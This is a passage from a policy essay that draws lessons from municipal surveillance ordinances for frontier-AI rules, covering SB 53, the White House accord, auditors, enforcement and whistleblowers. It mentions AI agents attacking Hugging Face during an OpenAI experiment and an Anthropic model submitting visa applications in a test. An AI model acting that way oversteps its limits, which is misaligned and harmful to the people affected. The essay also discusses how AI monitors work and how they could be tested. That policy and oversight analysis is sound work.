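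Two state legislatures have passed stronger rules that did not become law. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's original RAISE Act contained a similar ban, which the legislature removed in amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul. Unlike a surveillance ordinance, both bills would have left the first judgement about risk to the developer.

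Experience with the local ordinances supports the view that any required approval should come before first use. San Francisco's police kept using older tools for years without the required policies because nothing forced them to stop. For an AI developer, first use would mean something like giving an unfinished model access to the internet, well before its release.

The ordinances offer only an analogy for judging whether a public body could make that decision well. A council member knows roughly what a camera will do, but nobody can be sure what a half-trained model will do, and the people best placed to guess work for the company.

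San Diego's annual review, which gave opponents of the plate readers a second chance, is also difficult to copy. SB 53 requires a yearly review too, but the developer conducts it and no outside body votes on the result. A yearly vote on a model might come after the company had already replaced it, and an order to switch off a widely used model could disrupt thousands of businesses. It would make more sense to repeat the review after a serious incident or a large jump in the model's abilities. No city has tried this with its surveillance tools, so the suggestion is a guess.

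### Lists, promises and logs

An inventory is the easiest feature to apply to AI companies. San Francisco's auditors could count the missing police policies because the city had a list of tools to check against. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a model, but the public gets no such list of models that run only inside the company. A regulator could require one that shows which staff use each large model and whether the model can access the internet. The company could keep sensitive entries confidential, as San Francisco's auditors suggested for the sheriff's exempt tools.

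SB 53's framework resembles a use policy and has the same weakness as the policies New York's police wrote, because a developer that must follow its own promises has a reason to make them vague. OpenAI's promises, however, were specific enough to check. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, argued that the company may have broken SB 53 by releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

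A company that can be fined for breaking a clear promise but not for making a vague one will probably make its next framework vaguer. New York's police wrote fuller policies only after the council specified what each had to contain. That is good evidence for detailed legal requirements, although a company, unlike a police department, can move to another state or threaten to.

Logs are harder to audit at frontier developers, which record far more about their models than a police department records about its cameras. No auditor could read everything that hundreds of agents do in two days. Johnson notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or simply instruct the models to behave. An independent auditor would have to check the monitor as well as the logs. One way to check the monitor is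 to plant a few dozen forbidden actions in the records and count how many it catches.

The local record supports naming someone to check compliance. San Francisco's ordinance put nobody in charge of this, and Mountain View's police mostly audited their own officers while outside agencies searched the city's data. A developer that checks only what its customers do with a model could similarly miss what the model does during tests.

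### Who can punish a developer?

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law's heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above that threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

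When Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, he used public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, rather than SB 53. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities he sued. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. Bonta also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and orders to change the company's practices. Those orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

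When public officials in Oakland and San Francisco didn't sue, private groups brought most of the cases. A private right to sue AI developers would probably achieve less, because residents can't find out which safety steps a company skipped. It could still help a business like Hugging Face that knows it has been attacked, but a well-funded regulator looks like the better enforcer for everyone else.

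### Banning a use instead of a model

Bans on specific uses transfer well to model developers because they don't depend on how a model works. The AI Act forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. The ban covers anyone who sells or uses such a system, including a supplier like Clearview AI and a detective who searches with it. San Francisco's facial recognition ban applies only to city departments, though Baltimore's, which expired in 2022, also covered businesses.

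The EU AI Act's rule on live facial recognition binds the police who use it. They can scan public places in real time only to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Each country must first pass a law allowing these uses, and a court or independent authority must normally authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start scanning but must ask for authorisation within 24 hours. If refused, they must stop and delete the results. New Orleans's council dropped its own plan to require a judge's approval for face searches.

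Europe's exceptions are broad enough to cause disputes, and police can still scan recorded video under separate rules. The evasions in San Francisco and Austin suggest that regulators should also watch for officers who get results from someone else. For general-purpose models, a ban on a use such as designing a biological weapon would be easy to write, but customers rarely announce that purpose, and no city has had to enforce a comparable ban.

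### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is the nearest thing to a national scheme for American developers. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. It asks each company for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including measures to stop it hacking other systems
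- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them too
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems

In some ways this goes further than SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. It also includes controls while a model is still in training.

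On 3 December the companies agreed on dates for these steps. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The companies could therefore hire auditors a month before setting the standards the auditors are supposed to audit against.

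The companies choose and pay their own auditors. This is normal in financial auditing, but there, laws and professional rules set out what auditors must examine. The December commitment is only to hire an auditor. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that it sets no date for finishing the work. What the auditor may see will presumably depend on the contract, and a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor who reads summaries but no logs. By contrast, the European Commission can appoint its own experts and demand access to a model, including its source code.

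If the auditor finds a failure, the board committee learns of it. A board can dismiss executives, which is more power than Oakland's privacy commission had. But the committee answers to the company, and neither the public nor a regulator has a guaranteed right to see the report. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord carries no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

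A public promise may still gain some legal force. Bonta's case rests partly on the claim that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices. A company that announced an auditor and then ignored the accord's other terms could face the same claim from another state.

The government's AI task force has also told developers to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces that instruction to a test in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but this warning is not itself a penalty.

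The local record gives good reason to doubt a scheme that lets the audited organisation write the standards, choose the auditor and receive the findings. It can't show that the accord will fail, because companies worried about lawsuits and their reputation may hire tough auditors. The first evidence will be whether the companies name their auditors and publish any of the findings.

### Who may speak to an outside evaluator?

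An auditor also needs the company's staff to be willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

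OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further details.

Either account could be right. A developer has good reason to control what information it releases, since details of a successful attack could help the next attacker. But it could use the same policy to keep an evaluator from learning something embarrassing. METR published a detailed report on the attack in late August, so the company had not excluded it entirely. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the policy, which OpenAI holds. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, took the case as a sign that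 AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

SB 53's whistleblower protection might not have helped. Late amendments narrowed it to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The three may well have qualified, but the act protects disclosures only to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. An employee who gave the same information to a private evaluator such as METR might not be protected.

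This gap will matter more once the accord's auditors start work. A developer and its auditor could agree in advance which staff the auditor may question and how to handle sensitive material, and the law could forbid punishing anyone for an honest answer given under that agreement. The ordinances offer little guidance on protecting whistleblowers, but Oakland's long dispute over police records shows the problem with leaving access undefined.

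### Licences, disclosure or one national rule

Supporters of binding approval can point to Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment. A licence would require a developer to show that its test environment was secure before running a dangerous model. Fines and lawsuits come after the damage, and no company could pay for the worst accidents these models might cause. Voluntary promises are also weakest when a company fears falling behind its competitors, because that is when it has the most reason to neglect safety. Some campaigners want more than licensing. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a movement that wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

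Those who prefer disclosure and liability doubt that a licensing office would know what to require. No agreed test proves a frontier model safe, and one written today could be out of date within months. Large companies could afford the paperwork better than new ones, so licences might protect the firms they were meant to restrain. Liability puts the cost on the company that knows most about the risk and lets it find the cheapest way to prevent harm. Disclosure helps courts, customers and insurers judge whether the company tried to prevent it.

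The case for a single federal rule is stronger for models than for cameras. Residents of San Diego and Oakland can reasonably want different rules for their streets, but a developer sells the same model in every state, and filing fifty incident forms would occupy staff who could be fixing the problem. The value of a single rule depends on what it requires. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that the administration's task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If Congress displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act and left only the accord, developers would have uniform rules but almost no binding duties.

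The main disagreement about licensing is whether a public body could judge a model well enough to justify making everyone wait for its approval. Local experience offers only limited support for licensing, because councils often approved surveillance tools on thin reports and the officials who were supposed to check them had too few staff. A licensing office with the same resources would probably approve nearly every model, and developers could then advertise the approval.

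Disclosure alone hasn't worked well either. In New York, the policies it produced at first gave the public very little information. Disclosure worked better when someone outside the police department could check it and someone with power could act on the findings. For frontier developers, this evidence supports compulsory incident reports that cover models in testing, auditors whom the company can't choose freely, and a regulator able to halt a dangerous experiment. The regulator would need skilled staff and direct access to the models to use that last power sensibly, and would need them even more to license every release.
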